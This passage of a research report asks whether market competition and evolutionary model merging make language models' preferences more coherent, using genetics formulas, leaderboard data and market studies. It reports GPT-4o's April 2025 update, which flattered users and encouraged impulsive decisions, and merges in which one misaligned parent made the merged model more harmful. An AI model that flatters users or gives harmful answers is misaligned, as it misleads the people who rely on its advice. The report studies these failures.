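Choosing the proportions by hand takes a lot of guesswork. Akiba, Shing and colleagues (2024), in *Evolutionary Optimization of Model Merging Recipes*, automated it:

1. Take several fine-tuned descendants of one pretrained model.
2. Describe a merge by its settings, which state how heavily each layer draws on each parent and how many changes to drop.
3. Build merged models with many different settings and score each on a task, such as mathematics questions in Japanese.
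4. Move the settings towards those that scored well, and repeat.

Akiba and colleagues produced a Japanese model with mathematical skill and 7 billion weights that beat some Japanese models with 70 billion. They also searched over ways of stacking layers from different models, which does not require the models to share an ancestor.

This search evolves the settings but keeps the same parents. Later methods evolve the models themselves. In *EvoGM* (2026), the best merged models of one round become the parents of the next. *Competition and Attraction Improve Model Fusion* (2025) keeps an evolving archive of models and pairs parents whose strengths complement each other. These populations meet Lewontin's three conditions more clearly than the AI market does. They also evolve quickly, because new models need no training and only scoring them takes much computation. *Model Merging* (2026) describes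 a way to reduce that computation by a factor of about 50.

Two things limit how much such a search could increase coherence. First, it selects for whatever the test rewards. So far that has mostly been accuracy, so coherence would rise only if it accompanies accuracy. Second, averaging reduces variation. If each offspring scored halfway between two parents picked at random, the variance would halve every round, and no offspring could be more coherent than the best of the original models. The cheaper scoring method in *Model Merging* similarly treats a merged model's skill as a linear combination of its parents' skills. Real merges sometimes outperform every parent, but whether they can do so in coherence is unknown.

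### Safety and personality after merging

A merged model's safety can be far from the average of its parents'. A 2024 study by Hammoud and colleagues, summarised in *AlignMerge* (2025), found that a single misaligned parent can dominate a merge. The merged model gave more harmful answers while its scores on ordinary tasks hardly changed, and popular merging methods sometimes produced unsafe models even from safe parents. Newer methods reduce the problem. SafeMerge, from 2025, compares each fine-tuned layer with a safe reference model and restores the layers that deviate too much, which reduced harmful output in Llama 2 and Qwen models with little loss of performance. *AlignMerge* argues that such repairs don't guarantee that the next merge will be safe.

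Merging a post-trained model with its pretrained ancestor also weakens its safety. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) merged Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B with their respective ancestors in proportions from 10% to 90%. Scores on a test of toxic language fell as the ancestor's share grew and settled at about the ancestor's level, 43% to 60%. Scores for hazardous knowledge barely moved, and Qwen's stayed between 60% and 62%. A merged model can thus match one parent on one trait while another trait barely changes with the proportions.

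Personality traits follow the proportions much more closely, at least when only one is adjusted at a time. Sun, Baek and Kim (2025), in *Personality Vector*, fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to be high or low on each of the Big Five personality traits, such as agreeableness and extraversion, and computed a task vector for each. When they added one vector at different strengths, the strength and the matching questionnaire score had a correlation above 0.9. Agreeableness scores ranged from 1.1 to 4.9 on a five-point scale.

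With vectors for all five traits in one model, the average correlation fell to between 0.575 and 0.646, depending on the merging method. A plain instruction describing the desired personality did better, at 0.834. Even five vectors evidently interfere with one another. A coherent ranking of 500 outcomes, such as those Mazeika and colleagues used, requires far more dispositions to fit together.

### Three coherent parents and their offspring

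Suppose three models descend from one ancestor, and each has a transitive ranking of outcomes A, B and C. The utilities in this table are hypothetical.

| | A | B | C | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 10 | 6 | 0 | A over B over C |
| Model 2 | 0 | 10 | 3 | B over C over A |
| Model 3 | 8 | 0 | 10 | C over A over B |
| Average | 6.0 | 5.3 | 4.3 | A over B over C |

Majority voting would again turn these three rankings into a cycle. Averaging the models' utilities avoids this, because any three numbers can be put in order. However, the average depends on the scale of each model's utilities. Multiplying Model 2's utilities by ten would leave its own choices unchanged, but the average would then rank B over C over A, as Model 2 does. A parent with strong preferences can therefore dominate the average, which might be part of why one unsafe model can make a merged model unsafe.

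Weight merging is closer to averaging than to voting. Before a model answers, it gives each option a score, and Buchanan and Foster argue that the difference between two scores works like a difference in utility. When the weights change only slightly, the scores change almost in proportion, so adding a third of each of three models' task vectors to their ancestor gives every option roughly the average of the three models' scores.

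The match is approximate because a network's layers act on one another's outputs. A change that came from Model 1 can alter the effect of a change that came from Model 2, by an amount that varies from question to question. In the table, A leads C by 1.7 on average. If this interaction shifted the comparison between A and C by 2 points in C's favour, the merged model would prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, a cycle none of its parents has. TIES does use a kind of vote, but on the direction of each weight's change, which doesn't correspond to a choice between outcomes.

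The risk of cycles is greatest when the parents' preferences cancel out. If each model in the example gave 10 to its favourite, 6 to its second choice and 0 to its last, all three averages would be 5.3. The merged model ought to be indifferent, so even a tiny interaction would decide each answer. If those interactions were unrelated, the merged model would form cycles in a quarter of such triples, as often as a model that answered at random.

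Real parent models may not have a single preference ranking to pass on. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, tested seven models on four tasks and found that a mixture of several rankings often explained the models' inconsistent choices better than one ranking plus noise. Models that disagreed overall could still share some of the underlying rankings. A descendant model might likewise inherit all of its parent's rankings but follow them in different proportions, and comparing the two models' overall preferences would then understate the inheritance.

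No one appears to have published a direct test of whether preferences stay consistent after merging. Akiba and colleagues report that some of their merged models gave answers that lacked "logical coherence", but they were describing the reasoning in the text. Buchanan and Foster's two fine-tuned models would suit a first experiment, since they share an ancestor and have known utility functions. If merging averaged scores exactly, an equal merge would have a β of about 0.0020, slightly below the midpoint of 0.0023, because the less risk-averse model has stronger preferences and so counts for more. Researchers could check whether the merged model's choices fit that value and whether its preferences contain more cycles than either parent's.

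## How much selection a few generations and few competitors allow

The breeder's equation gives the gain from one round of selection. The total gain depends on the number of rounds, and the reliability of each round depends on the number of competitors. Geneticists often study thousands of individuals over many generations, whereas about nine developers compete to build leading language models, and each pretrains a new model roughly once a year.

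### Counting generations

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines results from more than 50 benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In 2026 it traced which model had held the top score since GPT-4's release in March 2023. GPT-4 led for 352 days, until Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024. The lead changed 17 times in all by June 2026, and the median stay at the top was about seven weeks.

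The 17 changes of lead amount to fewer than 17 rounds of selection, because Epoch AI counts models rather than developers and the lead often passes between two models from the same company. By the scores in its table, the lead went from GPT-5 in August 2025 to GPT-5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2 Pro, GPT-5.3 Codex, GPT-5.4 Pro and GPT-5.5 Pro. Only two of those six changes moved it to a different developer. Some leads are also too small to trust. GPT-5.3 Codex and Claude Opus 4.6 came out on the same day and scored 155.9 and 155.6, each with an uncertainty range about ten points wide. In June 2026 ProPakistani, a news site, reported that Epoch AI had ranked Claude Fable 5 one point above GPT-5.5 Pro, but Epoch AI's table for the 17 changes puts GPT-5.5 Pro ahead by 0.3 points.

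Even a clear change of lead between two companies isn't necessarily a round of selection. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 Pro 23 days after Gemini 3 Pro took the lead in November 2025, so OpenAI's lineage continued. As in the earlier example of three companies, selection has no effect if every developer's model has exactly one successor. Losing the lead matters only if the lineage then contributes less to later models, which could happen if the developer gives up or can't pay for its next pretraining run, or if rivals copy its methods less.

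Most releases are also not new generations. Anthropic released six versions of Claude Opus between May 2025 and May 2026, and OpenAI went from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5 in under nine months. Developers seldom disclose which releases have a newly pretrained network, but Epoch AI's estimates of training computation give some evidence for Chinese models. For DeepSeek, the estimates in units of 10²⁴ operations are 3.3 for the March 2025 version of V3, 3.6 for V3.1 in August, 4.2 for V3.2 in December, and 9.7 for V4 Pro in April 2026. This pattern is what one would expect if DeepSeek kept training one network for a year and then started a new one. The estimates for Z.ai's GLM-4.5, 4.6 and 4.7 are identical.

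Version numbers are a rougher guide. Anthropic went from Claude 3 to Claude 4 in 15 months, and from Claude 4 to Claude Fable 5 in 13. OpenAI took 29 months to go from GPT-4 to GPT-5, while xAI took five to go from Grok 3 to Grok 4. A typical developer seems to release one new generation a year, or two at most, which makes three to six generations between GPT-4's release and June 2026.

Generations also accumulate gradually. *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices* measures them by the share of the population that is newly created. If six of nine developers pretrained a new model in a given year, that year would count as two-thirds of a generation.

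Selection also requires many competitors to drop out and be replaced, which has hardly happened among leading developers. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI, Meta, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai all released a model between April and June 2026, and the best model from each scored within about 12 points of the leader. Every model to reach the frontier since 2023 came from the United States, according to Epoch AI, but Chinese developers kept competing while trailing by seven months on average. Meta came closest to dropping out when its Llama line ended, but it continued with a new model. Llama 4 Scout scored about 131 in April 2025, and a year later Meta released Muse Spark, which scored about 155.

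### Why chance matters more in a small population

Drift, change due to luck in which individuals reproduce, is strongest in small populations. Kimura (1991), in *Recent development of the neutral theory viewed from the Wrightian tradition*, argued that drift and mutation are the main causes of evolution at the molecular level.

A formula that Kimura had derived earlier shows how population size matters. Suppose a share p of a population of size N carries a variant that gives them a proportional advantage s in reproduction. For organisms with a single copy of each gene, *Selection on metabolic pathway function in the presence of mutation-selection-drift balance* gives the probability that the variant eventually takes over as

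(1 − e^(−2Nsp)) / (1 − e^(−2Ns))

A 3% advantage makes almost no difference to whether a variant takes over a population of six. If the variant starts in one individual, its probability of taking over is 19%, compared with 17% for a variant with no advantage. In a population of a million, the same advantage raises the probability from one in a million to about 6%.

The usual rule of thumb is that selection outweighs drift when Ns is larger than about 1. Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022), in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*, calculated how strongly selection favours the better of two gene variants in the long run, and found that its influence rises most steeply around that value. With six lineages, s would have to be about 17%. A training recipe with that advantage, used by one developer in six, would have about a 33% chance of taking over, twice what luck alone would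 give it. (The formula is only approximate for such small populations.)

In selection for coherence, "chance" includes every reason for a model's success that is unrelated to coherence. A model may succeed because it is cheap or because it comes with a popular phone. These reasons aren't random to the companies involved, but if they are unrelated to coherence, they affect average coherence as random selection would.

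### Six lineages and three founders

Suppose there are six lineages, and the three with the best-selling models produce the next generation. Six is a compromise between the few developers that have held the lead and the nine that are still competing, and replacing half of the lineages each generation assumes far more turnover than the record shows. Suppose also that coherence has a correlation of 0.2 with success and a heritability of 0.3. The correlation is an assumption, to be compared with evidence from the market, and the heritability is within the range of 0.1 to 0.4 that the data on cooperation suggested.

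1. Measure success in standard deviations from the average. If it follows a bell curve, the best of six scores 1.27 on average, the second 0.64, and the third 0.20.
2. The mean of these is 0.70. Geneticists call this the *selection intensity*. Picking the better half of a very large population would give 0.80, so a population of six loses about a tenth of the possible intensity.
3. Only a fifth of that advantage shows up in coherence. The selection differential is 0.2 × 0.70 = 0.14 standard deviations.
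4. The response is 0.3 × 0.14, or about 0.04 standard deviations per generation. After four generations, it is 0.17.

The effect of luck on which three lineages succeed can be calculated in the same way. If three of six lineages are picked at random, their average coherence typically differs from the average of all six by √(1/3 × 1/2) = 0.41 standard deviations. A correlation of 0.2 between coherence and success lowers this only to 0.40. Multiplying by the heritability gives a typical random change of 0.12 per generation. These changes partly cancel, so their total grows with the square root of the number of rounds, reaching about 0.24 after four.

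The expected gain after four generations is therefore smaller than the typical effect of luck, and there is about one chance in four that selection would leave the average lower than it started. The expected gain would match the typical effect of luck after about eight generations and be twice as large after about 33, which would be in the 2050s at one generation a year.

On the ladder test of Ajayi and colleagues, the standard deviation between models is about 15 percentage points. With that spread, the gain from selection after four generations would be 2.5 points, and luck would typically move the average by 3.6 points. Turning reasoning on or off changed one model's score by 33 points.

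Producing new models adds more randomness. If they vary as much as their parents did, 91% of their variance comes from sources other than the parent. The average of six new models would then typically differ from its expected value by 0.39 standard deviations, nine times the gain from one round of selection. A rise or fall in average coherence between two generations would therefore be almost no evidence about selection.

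### Changing the assumptions

The figures in this table are in standard deviations, with heritability at 0.3 throughout and the randomness of making offspring left out.

| Lineages | Founders of the next generation | Correlation with success | Generations | Expected gain | Typical effect of luck |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 3 | 0.2 | 4 | 0.17 | 0.24 |
| 12 | 6 | 0.2 | 4 | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| 60 | 30 | 0.2 | 4 | 0.19 | 0.08 |
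| 6 | 1 | 0.2 | 4 | 0.30 | 0.54 |
| 6 | 3 | 0.6 | 4 | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| 6 | 3 | 0.2 | 20 | 0.84 | 0.54 |

Adding lineages hardly increases the gain but makes it much more reliable. A stronger correlation helps most, because it triples the gain without adding random variation. More rounds also help, though the last row assumes that successors regress towards the current average. If they regress towards a fixed level instead, the fidelity cap limits the gain to 0.06 however many rounds follow.

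Higher heritability would multiply the expected gain and the effect of luck by the same factor, so it helps only if what a model inherits can build up over many rounds.

If a single winner in a market founds the whole next generation, the expected gain is larger, but the result depends even more on luck. The only differences between lineages are then those that appear afterwards. Hledík and colleagues note the same problem in animal breeding and in genetic algorithms, which are computer programs that evolve solutions. Beyond some point, stricter selection increases the immediate response but reduces the long-run response, because it uses up diversity.

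The actual market is at the other extreme. If one of nine lineages ended in each generation and a copy of another replaced it, the selection intensity would be 0.19 and the expected gain 0.01 standard deviations per generation. Earlier examples assumed a selection differential of half a standard deviation, which was generous. With three founders out of six, a differential that large would require a correlation of about 0.7 between coherence and success.

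### Speed limits on selection

In 1957 the geneticist J. B. S. Haldane argued that there is a limit to how fast selection can work. For a new gene to replace an old one, carriers of the old one must die or fail to reproduce, and a species can produce only so many extra offspring to make up for them, according to an essay in Inference. Haldane estimated that a typical replacement takes about 300 generations.

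Kimura (1961), in *Natural selection as the process of accumulating genetic information in adaptive evolution*, defined the information in a genome as the negative logarithm of the probability that it would arise by chance. An outcome with a probability of one in eight carries three bits of information, because three halvings reduce eight possibilities to one.

In 1995 R. P. Worden used this approach to argue for a limit on the order of one bit per generation. Yudkowsky's *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound* (2007) explained the limit with an example. If two parents have 16 children and only two survive, selection has removed seven-eighths of them and can add at most three bits. He thought one bit was more realistic for mammals. That limit applies to the whole gene pool, so it is divided among all the traits under selection. An animal with a gene that gives it 50% more offspring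 will often outcompete one with a gene that adds 1%, so selection does little to spread the 1% gene.

By this measure, choosing three lineages out of six gives one bit of selection per generation, or four bits in four generations. Selection on price, speed, programming skill and brand leaves fewer of those bits for coherence.

Hledík and colleagues measure the information selection supplies by how far it makes the result differ from what chance alone would produce. For two bell curves of equal width whose centres are d standard deviations apart, the difference is d²/(2 ln 2) bits, where one bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question with even odds. In the six-lineage example, the gain of 0.17 is 0.7 times the effect of luck, so d is 0.7 and four generations of selection supply only about a third of a bit about coherence.

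#### Do the limits apply to AI models?

Biologists have disputed these limits from the start. Kimura and Crow, in *Natural selection and gene substitution*, reported the mathematician William Feller's objection that the cost could be much lower than Haldane calculated, because he ignored changes in population size. Darlington compared six hypothetical cases and also concluded that Haldane had overstated the cost, for example because strong selection completes a replacement quickly. But he thought the remaining costs were still heavy enough that most species are only "a little better than their competitors for the time being".

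Sexual reproduction loosens the limits further. Yudkowsky had extended his argument to claim that the human genome could hold at most 25 megabytes of meaningful information, but he withdrew the claim after his own simulation contradicted it. According to a summary on LessWrong, a discussion site, he had wrongly assumed that each death removes only one harmful mutation. Sexual reproduction shuffles the parents' genes, so some offspring inherit many harmful mutations, and one death can remove them all. The physicist David MacKay calculated that this shuffling could let a population gain information at a rate that grows with the square root of genome length. His calculation assumes that each gene adds to fitness independently, which is often untrue.

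Hledík and colleagues proved a more general bound that is looser than Kimura's and Worden's by a factor equal to the population size. Populations approach this bound only when selection on each gene is weak. For six lineages, the factor is six, so selecting half of them could supply at most six bits per generation. The correction raises the limit much more for large populations than it would for a handful of companies.

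AI developers do something like shuffling genes when they borrow from several rivals or merge models, so one success can spread several improvements. They can also add improvements they designed, to which none of these limits applies.

The most important objection came from the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in a comment on Yudkowsky's post. He imagined code that mostly writes itself, partly at random and partly as a consequence of earlier lines, while a programmer may correct only K bits along the way. In one sense, the finished program contains only K bits of chosen information. But nearly every line could still do something useful, because each correction can affect many later lines. Yudkowsky agreed that the limit doesn't apply to the number of DNA letters that change.

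Coherence illustrates Aaronson's point. Random choices between each pair of three outcomes avoid a cycle three-quarters of the time, so by Kimura's definition their consistency amounts to only 0.4 bits. A model that chose at random between every pair of Mazeika and colleagues' 500 outcomes would rank them all consistently with a probability of about 2 to the power of −121,000, so consistency across the whole list amounts to about 121,000 bits. At six bits per generation, selection would need about 20,000 generations to supply them.

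Models have nevertheless become nearly free of cycles on that list within a few years. Market selection has had far too few rounds to make models this consistent, so the consistency must come from training, which adjusts billions of weights and can produce a general rule that covers every pair. But choosing between two training recipes takes only one bit of selection, and that choice could change a model's answers on thousands of pairs. The speed limits rule out a market that assembles coherent preferences piece by piece, but not one that picks the more coherent of two recipes, provided that developers have already invented both and luck doesn't decide the choice.

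### Faster selection among agents, prompts and variants

A defender of the argument from competition could reply that we should count agents and model variants instead of pretrained models. Companies run many agents on each model, with different instructions, and can replace the worst of them every week. Developers have also made more than a million variants of open models. Both populations are large and turn over quickly, so neither has the six-lineage market's problems of few competitors and few generations.

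Suppose a company runs 1,000 agents, keeps the 100 that earn the most, and fills the other places with slightly reworded copies of their prompts. The selection intensity is 1.75. The prompts are copied almost exactly, so heritability might be 0.9. With the same correlation of 0.2 between coherence and success, one round raises average coherence by 0.32 standard deviations, while chance typically shifts it by 0.08. The gain is nearly twice that from four generations of models, with much less noise.

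The two figures are on different scales, though. Agents that share a model's weights probably differ less in coherence than models from different companies do, so 0.32 of those agents' standard deviation may be a small change in absolute terms. Rewording a prompt also can't produce much variation in a trait that depends mostly on the weights. In the market that Pilgrim and colleagues simulated, 25 rounds were enough to change accuracy a lot, but accuracy at arithmetic depends heavily on whether the prompt tells the model to work through the steps. This doesn't show that a prompt can make a model rank unlike outcomes more consistently. A prompt can sometimes encourage reasoning, but reasoning had mixed effects on that consistency.

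Open-weight variants can differ more, because fine-tuning changes the weights. But each family starts from one pretrained network and stops growing when users move to a newer one. In the Granite 3.1 family tree, most branches stopped after one step.

Fast selection has a lasting effect only if its gains reach the next pretrained model. This could happen if a developer trained the new model on transcripts from its most successful agents, or if users carried their best prompts over. Suppose that fast selection raises coherence by one standard deviation (measured between models) during each model's lifetime, and that the next model keeps 30% of its predecessor's final coherence above a fixed level. Under the fidelity cap, each new model would eventually start 0.43 standard deviations above that level and finish 1.43 above it. Selection would have to rebuild most of the gain for every new model.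 The agents that people used would still be noticeably more coherent, which may be all the argument's defenders need.

The fastest feedback loop is inside the developer. *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning*, an essay on markets and learning, describes many systems as two nested processes. The outer one is slow and wasteful but tied to real results, such as bankruptcy or death. It constrains a faster inner process that learns from much richer feedback but may learn the wrong thing. In the essay's example, a business owner whose only feedback is whether the business goes bankrupt gets a single bit after billions of decisions and can't tell which of them mattered. A developer whose model sells badly is slightly better off because customers complain about particular faults, but it still can't tell from sales figures which training choice made the model inconsistent.

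Reinforcement learning and internal tests, by contrast, can score millions of individual answers before release. If developers reward consistency at that stage, coherence can rise within a single generation, and the market then mainly penalizes developers whose tests misled them. On this account, competition still matters because it gives developers who believe that coherence affects sales a reason to train for it. This can happen even if incoherent models stay in use and coherent ones have no successors.

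## Whether market success depends on coherence

The six-lineage estimate assumed a correlation of 0.2 between a model's coherence and its success. Nobody has measured that correlation, but the same calculation shows how strong it would have to be for the argument from competition to work. Over four generations, the gain from selection equals the typical effect of luck if the correlation is about 0.3, and is twice that effect if the correlation is about 0.5, whatever the heritability. Coherence would account for about 9% of the variance in success at a correlation of 0.3 and about 25% at 0.5, with capability, price, distribution, brand, existing contracts and luck accounting for the rest.

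### What moves a model's market share

The best public data on switching come from OpenRouter, a service that gives app developers access to hundreds of models through one interface. *Demand for LLMs* (Fradkin, 2025) tracks daily usage there from January to April 2025. Usage of Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet jumped on release and settled within a few weeks. Usage of Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell at the same time, but usage of GPT-4o, DeepSeek and Llama did not visibly change. Two Gemini releases gained users quickly without an obvious loss to any rival. So even a successful release may only replace its own predecessor or enlarge the market, without taking users from a competing lineage.

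Capability and price explain only part of the pattern. Developers used Claude 3.7 Sonnet more than Gemini 2.5 Pro, although it cost more ($3 per million tokens against $1.25) and scored lower on a coding benchmark (60.4% against 72.9%). Fradkin suggests that Claude may have qualities that benchmarks miss, a stronger brand, or better integration with coding tools. Coherence could be one of those missed qualities, since a benchmark of separate exercises would not penalise an assistant that undoes its own earlier work. The usage data cannot distinguish this explanation from the other two.

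In *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) added data from Microsoft's Azure cloud service. They found frequent turnover among the leading models, and most firms used mainly one model. Open models cost about 90% less than closed models of the same measured intelligence, yet they consistently supplied less than 30% of the tokens, according to a passage quoted in *Tokens Aren't Fungible*. But buyers do care about capability. A later version of the study, quoted in the newsletter *LLMs werden radikal billiger*, reports that the median token-weighted intelligence score of models in use rose from 0.30 to 0.44 during 2025, as firms spent their savings from falling prices on better models.

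How much price matters is less clear. *State of AI* (Aubakirova and colleagues, 2026), which also used OpenRouter data, found that a 10% lower price went with only 0.5–0.7% more usage. Demirer and colleagues' preliminary estimate implies slightly more than 10%. The *State of AI* figure compares different models, and the expensive ones are often better, so it probably understates how much a price cut would increase any one model's usage.

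Market success also depends on timing. Most users of a new model on OpenRouter leave within months, but about 40% of those who adopted Claude 4 Sonnet in May 2025 or Gemini 2.5 Pro in June were still active in the fifth month. Aubakirova and colleagues, who include OpenRouter staff and whose lead author works at the investment firm a16z, think these users had found the first model that could do a job they needed done, then built their systems around it, which made switching difficult. A slightly more coherent model released two months later might not win them over.

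Different buyers also want different things. Programming and technology make up over 80% of Claude's usage on OpenRouter, while role-play and storytelling, where stable preferences matter least, make up over half the usage of open models.

OpenRouter does not cover ChatGPT's own app or most large companies' direct contracts, where default settings and existing agreements probably matter more. In late 2025, some consumer apps offered xAI's model for free, and its usage spread from programming into role-play and academic work, which may show how much distribution affects usage.

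### How noisy the public signals are

Buyers who cannot test every model rely on rankings. The best known is Chatbot Arena, where a visitor types a prompt, receives answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined two million of these comparisons, covering 243 models from 42 providers, and found that a few companies could test many versions privately and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 private versions before releasing Llama 4.

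Publishing only the highest score among several versions inflates that score even when the versions are equally good. If the scores of 27 such versions differ only by measurement error, the highest will on average be about two standard errors above the true value. A company that submits one version gets no such bonus, so the published ranking partly measures how many versions each company tried.

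Companies also received very different amounts of data from the site. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of it, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7%. When they raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70%, its win rate on a test drawn from similar prompts rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard and began the investigation after noticing that visitors rarely saw its model. They therefore have an interest in the result, but they also acknowledge that the organisers may have introduced these problems gradually, through successive concessions to large providers.

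This leaderboard would measure coherence poorly even if it were perfectly fair. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) argues that such rankings measure how persuasive typical users find the answers, rather than how models perform in long, consequential tasks. A visitor who sees one pair of answers cannot tell whether the winning model would reverse its recommendation if the question were worded differently. A market that relied on these votes could select for coherence only if coherent models also tended to have some other quality that shows in a single answer.

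### What users rewarded in GPT-4o

In two episodes at OpenAI, users directly rewarded a model's disposition. In the first, the company began releasing an update to GPT-4o on 24 April 2025 that flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the update passed review. Training had included a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. The automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and launched the update because of the positive user response. It began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

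These users were selecting against coherence, at least as the forced-choice tests measure it, because a sycophantic model's preferences follow the user's and change when the user pushes back. Anthropic measures sycophancy partly by whether a model is willing to hold a position. Its classifier found sycophantic behaviour in 9% of conversations in which people sought personal guidance from Claude, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality, according to 2026 figures quoted by Willison, a software developer and blogger.

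Whether the flattering model was coherent depends on the chosen list of outcomes, as Shah argues about coherence in general. If the list contains only "the user is pleased" and "the user is not pleased", a defender of the argument from competition could correctly call the model perfectly coherent, because it always ranked a pleased user above everything else. That coherence does not help someone who relies on the model's advice about contracts or medical treatments, since the advice still changes with the wording of the question.

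The second episode came in August 2025, when OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT with no notice period (Willison, 2025). Users protested, and the company restored the model for paying customers within days, according to Ticong's (2025) *OpenAI Reinstates GPT-4o Amid Subscription Cancellations*. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted he had underestimated how much people valued things about GPT-4o "even if GPT-5 performs better in most ways" (Thurrott, *OpenAI Brings Back its GPT-4o Model to ChatGPT Following GPT-5 Criticism*).

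Users wanted the conversational style and sense of warmth back. These are matters of content, since a warm model and a cold one could be equally coherent. People may also have valued familiarity. A user who has learned how a model responds has reason to want the next version to respond the same way, but this is consistency between versions, and a model with circular preferences can still be familiar.

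The episode is better evidence of inheritance than of selection for coherence. OpenAI (2026) said that the feedback "directly shaped GPT‑5.1 and GPT‑5.2", which had improved personality and new controls for warmth. Users had rewarded a trait in an old model, and the developer deliberately built it into later ones. OpenAI could do this because users could say what they missed and developers could recognise it, but users have never run a comparable campaign for fewer preference cycles.

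OpenAI finally retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, when 0.1% of users still chose it each day. That figure understates the model's appeal, because it counts all ChatGPT users, most of whom do not pay, and OpenAI had restored GPT-4o only for paying users. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports renewed protests, partly over the successor's colder personality, but OpenAI did not keep the model for this strongly committed minority.

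In a March 2026 note on Marginal Revolution, *Consumers vs. mates as a source of selection pressure*, the economist Tyler Cowen treats purchases of AI models as a kind of reproduction. A satisfied customer buys the next model from the same company, and the revenue pays for its development. He expects consumers to select for usefulness and sycophancy, and military buyers for obedience. He considers these pressures fairly benign and worries mainly about people who give AI systems bad orders.

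Coherence is not on his list. Usefulness probably favours coherence on long tasks, while sycophancy works against it. Obedience could increase or reduce coherence, because a model that follows one person's consistent orders will look coherent, while a model that obeys many people will take on their disagreements.

### Preferences that do not change the work

Buyers can reward a model's preferences only if those preferences affect what it does for them. Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested for this effect in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*. They first ran Mazeika and colleagues' forced-choice procedure on seven models, which chose between outcomes such as saving people of a given nationality or enacting a policy. The fitted utilities predicted 94.4% of the choices not used to fit them.

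They then gave the models ordinary writing tasks: essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations from Chinese. Each model wrote two versions of each piece. Both times, the instructions said that the piece was part of a competition and that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if it won. For one version, the model had ranked the promised outcome high, and for the other, it had ranked the promised outcome low. Three language models compared the two versions without seeing the promised outcomes. The table gives the results of this test and of three controls.

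| What differed between the two sets of instructions | Win rate | Which version won at this rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly ranked or low-ranked outcome | 51.2% | Highly ranked | 48.7–53.6% |
| Appeal to make an effort, or none | 76.8% | With the appeal | 71.8–81.8% |
| "World-class" or "skilled" writer | 61.2% | "World-class" | 57.1–65.7% |
| Harmful outcome, or no outcome | 40.5% | Harmful | 35.7–45.3% |

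The models wrote no better for outcomes they preferred. The controls rule out the simplest explanations, that the judges could not detect better work or that the models ignored the instructions. Neither larger gaps in utility nor the prospect of saving 1,000 people improved the work, and letting the models reason first made no difference on the essays.

Preferences can still matter to buyers despite this result. A professional translator can work equally hard for every client and still have coherent preferences among them. Preferences may matter more when a model gives advice or chooses between options. Zhou and Ackerman cite a study by Slama and others in which models' preferences predicted their advice on donations and which requests they refused, but had mixed or no effects on task performance. An incoherent ranking would presumably lead to inconsistent advice and erratic choices for customers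 rather than worse prose.

The coherence that matters for selection, then, is consistency in the choices a model makes while working for someone. Questionnaire scores may be a poor measure of this consistency. They also vary too little for much selection between models, since the seven models' average accuracies ranged only from 93.4% to 95.6%. Zhou and Ackerman did not test the most capable models, whose preferences could influence their work more.

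The direct effect of coherence on sales could grow as agents take on longer jobs. Aubakirova and colleagues expect buyers to focus more on the cost per successful outcome than on the cost per token, and say that developers may prefer a faster, purpose-built model to a cheaper but unpredictable one. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* describes a scenario in which companies stop checking an AI system's work after months or years without needing to correct it. An agent that contradicts itself would take longer to earn that trust. Once the checks end, however, customers would notice its incoherence only through bad results.

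### Selection among firms

Economists have argued for decades about whether competition makes firms behave rationally. In *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (1950), Armen Alchian pointed out that markets reward realised profits, whatever produced them. He imagined thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on roads picked at random, only one of which has petrol stations. An observer can predict which travellers will keep going, even though none of them reasoned well. Success is also relative, he added, so the fastest runner wins even if everyone is loafing. By the same logic, a model with badly incoherent preferences can succeed in the market if its rivals' preferences are no more coherent.

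Milton Friedman made the point more strongly in 1953. He argued that firms prosper when they behave as if they were maximising returns, whether by calculation, habit or chance, and that the rest lose resources. The argument about AI models is similar, but its criterion is coherence rather than returns. Competition favours whatever raises a firm's returns, and a developer's returns depend on its model's coherence only as far as customers will pay for it.

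In a 2006 paper, Lawrence Blume and David Easley worked out when the argument holds for traders in financial markets. If people can trade claims on every possible event, only patience and the accuracy of their beliefs determine who survives in the long run. Among equally patient traders, those with the most accurate beliefs end up with all the wealth. When people cannot trade claims on some events, less accurate traders may survive. The market for AI models resembles the second case, because nobody can buy insurance against every fault in a model.

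Their result is also about beliefs. Every trader in their model already maximises expected utility, so the result cannot show that markets eliminate incoherent agents. Accurate beliefs are closer to what this report calls capability than to coherence. The counterpart of a patient trader is a developer whose investors accept years of losses, which can outlast a developer with a better AI model.

Studies of firms suggest that market selection is slow and imprecise. A 2015 paper by Giovanni Dosi and colleagues found that productivity accounted for at most about a fifth of the variation in growth among manufacturers in France, Germany, Britain and the United States. In 2008, Lucia Foster, John Haltiwanger and Chad Syverson reported that even among American plants making simple goods such as concrete and ice, survival depended more on demand than on technical efficiency. Factories are an imperfect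 comparison, because customers switch models faster than they switch suppliers of concrete. But productivity directly affects a factory's costs, while coherence is much less directly connected to a developer's revenue.

### Selection by association

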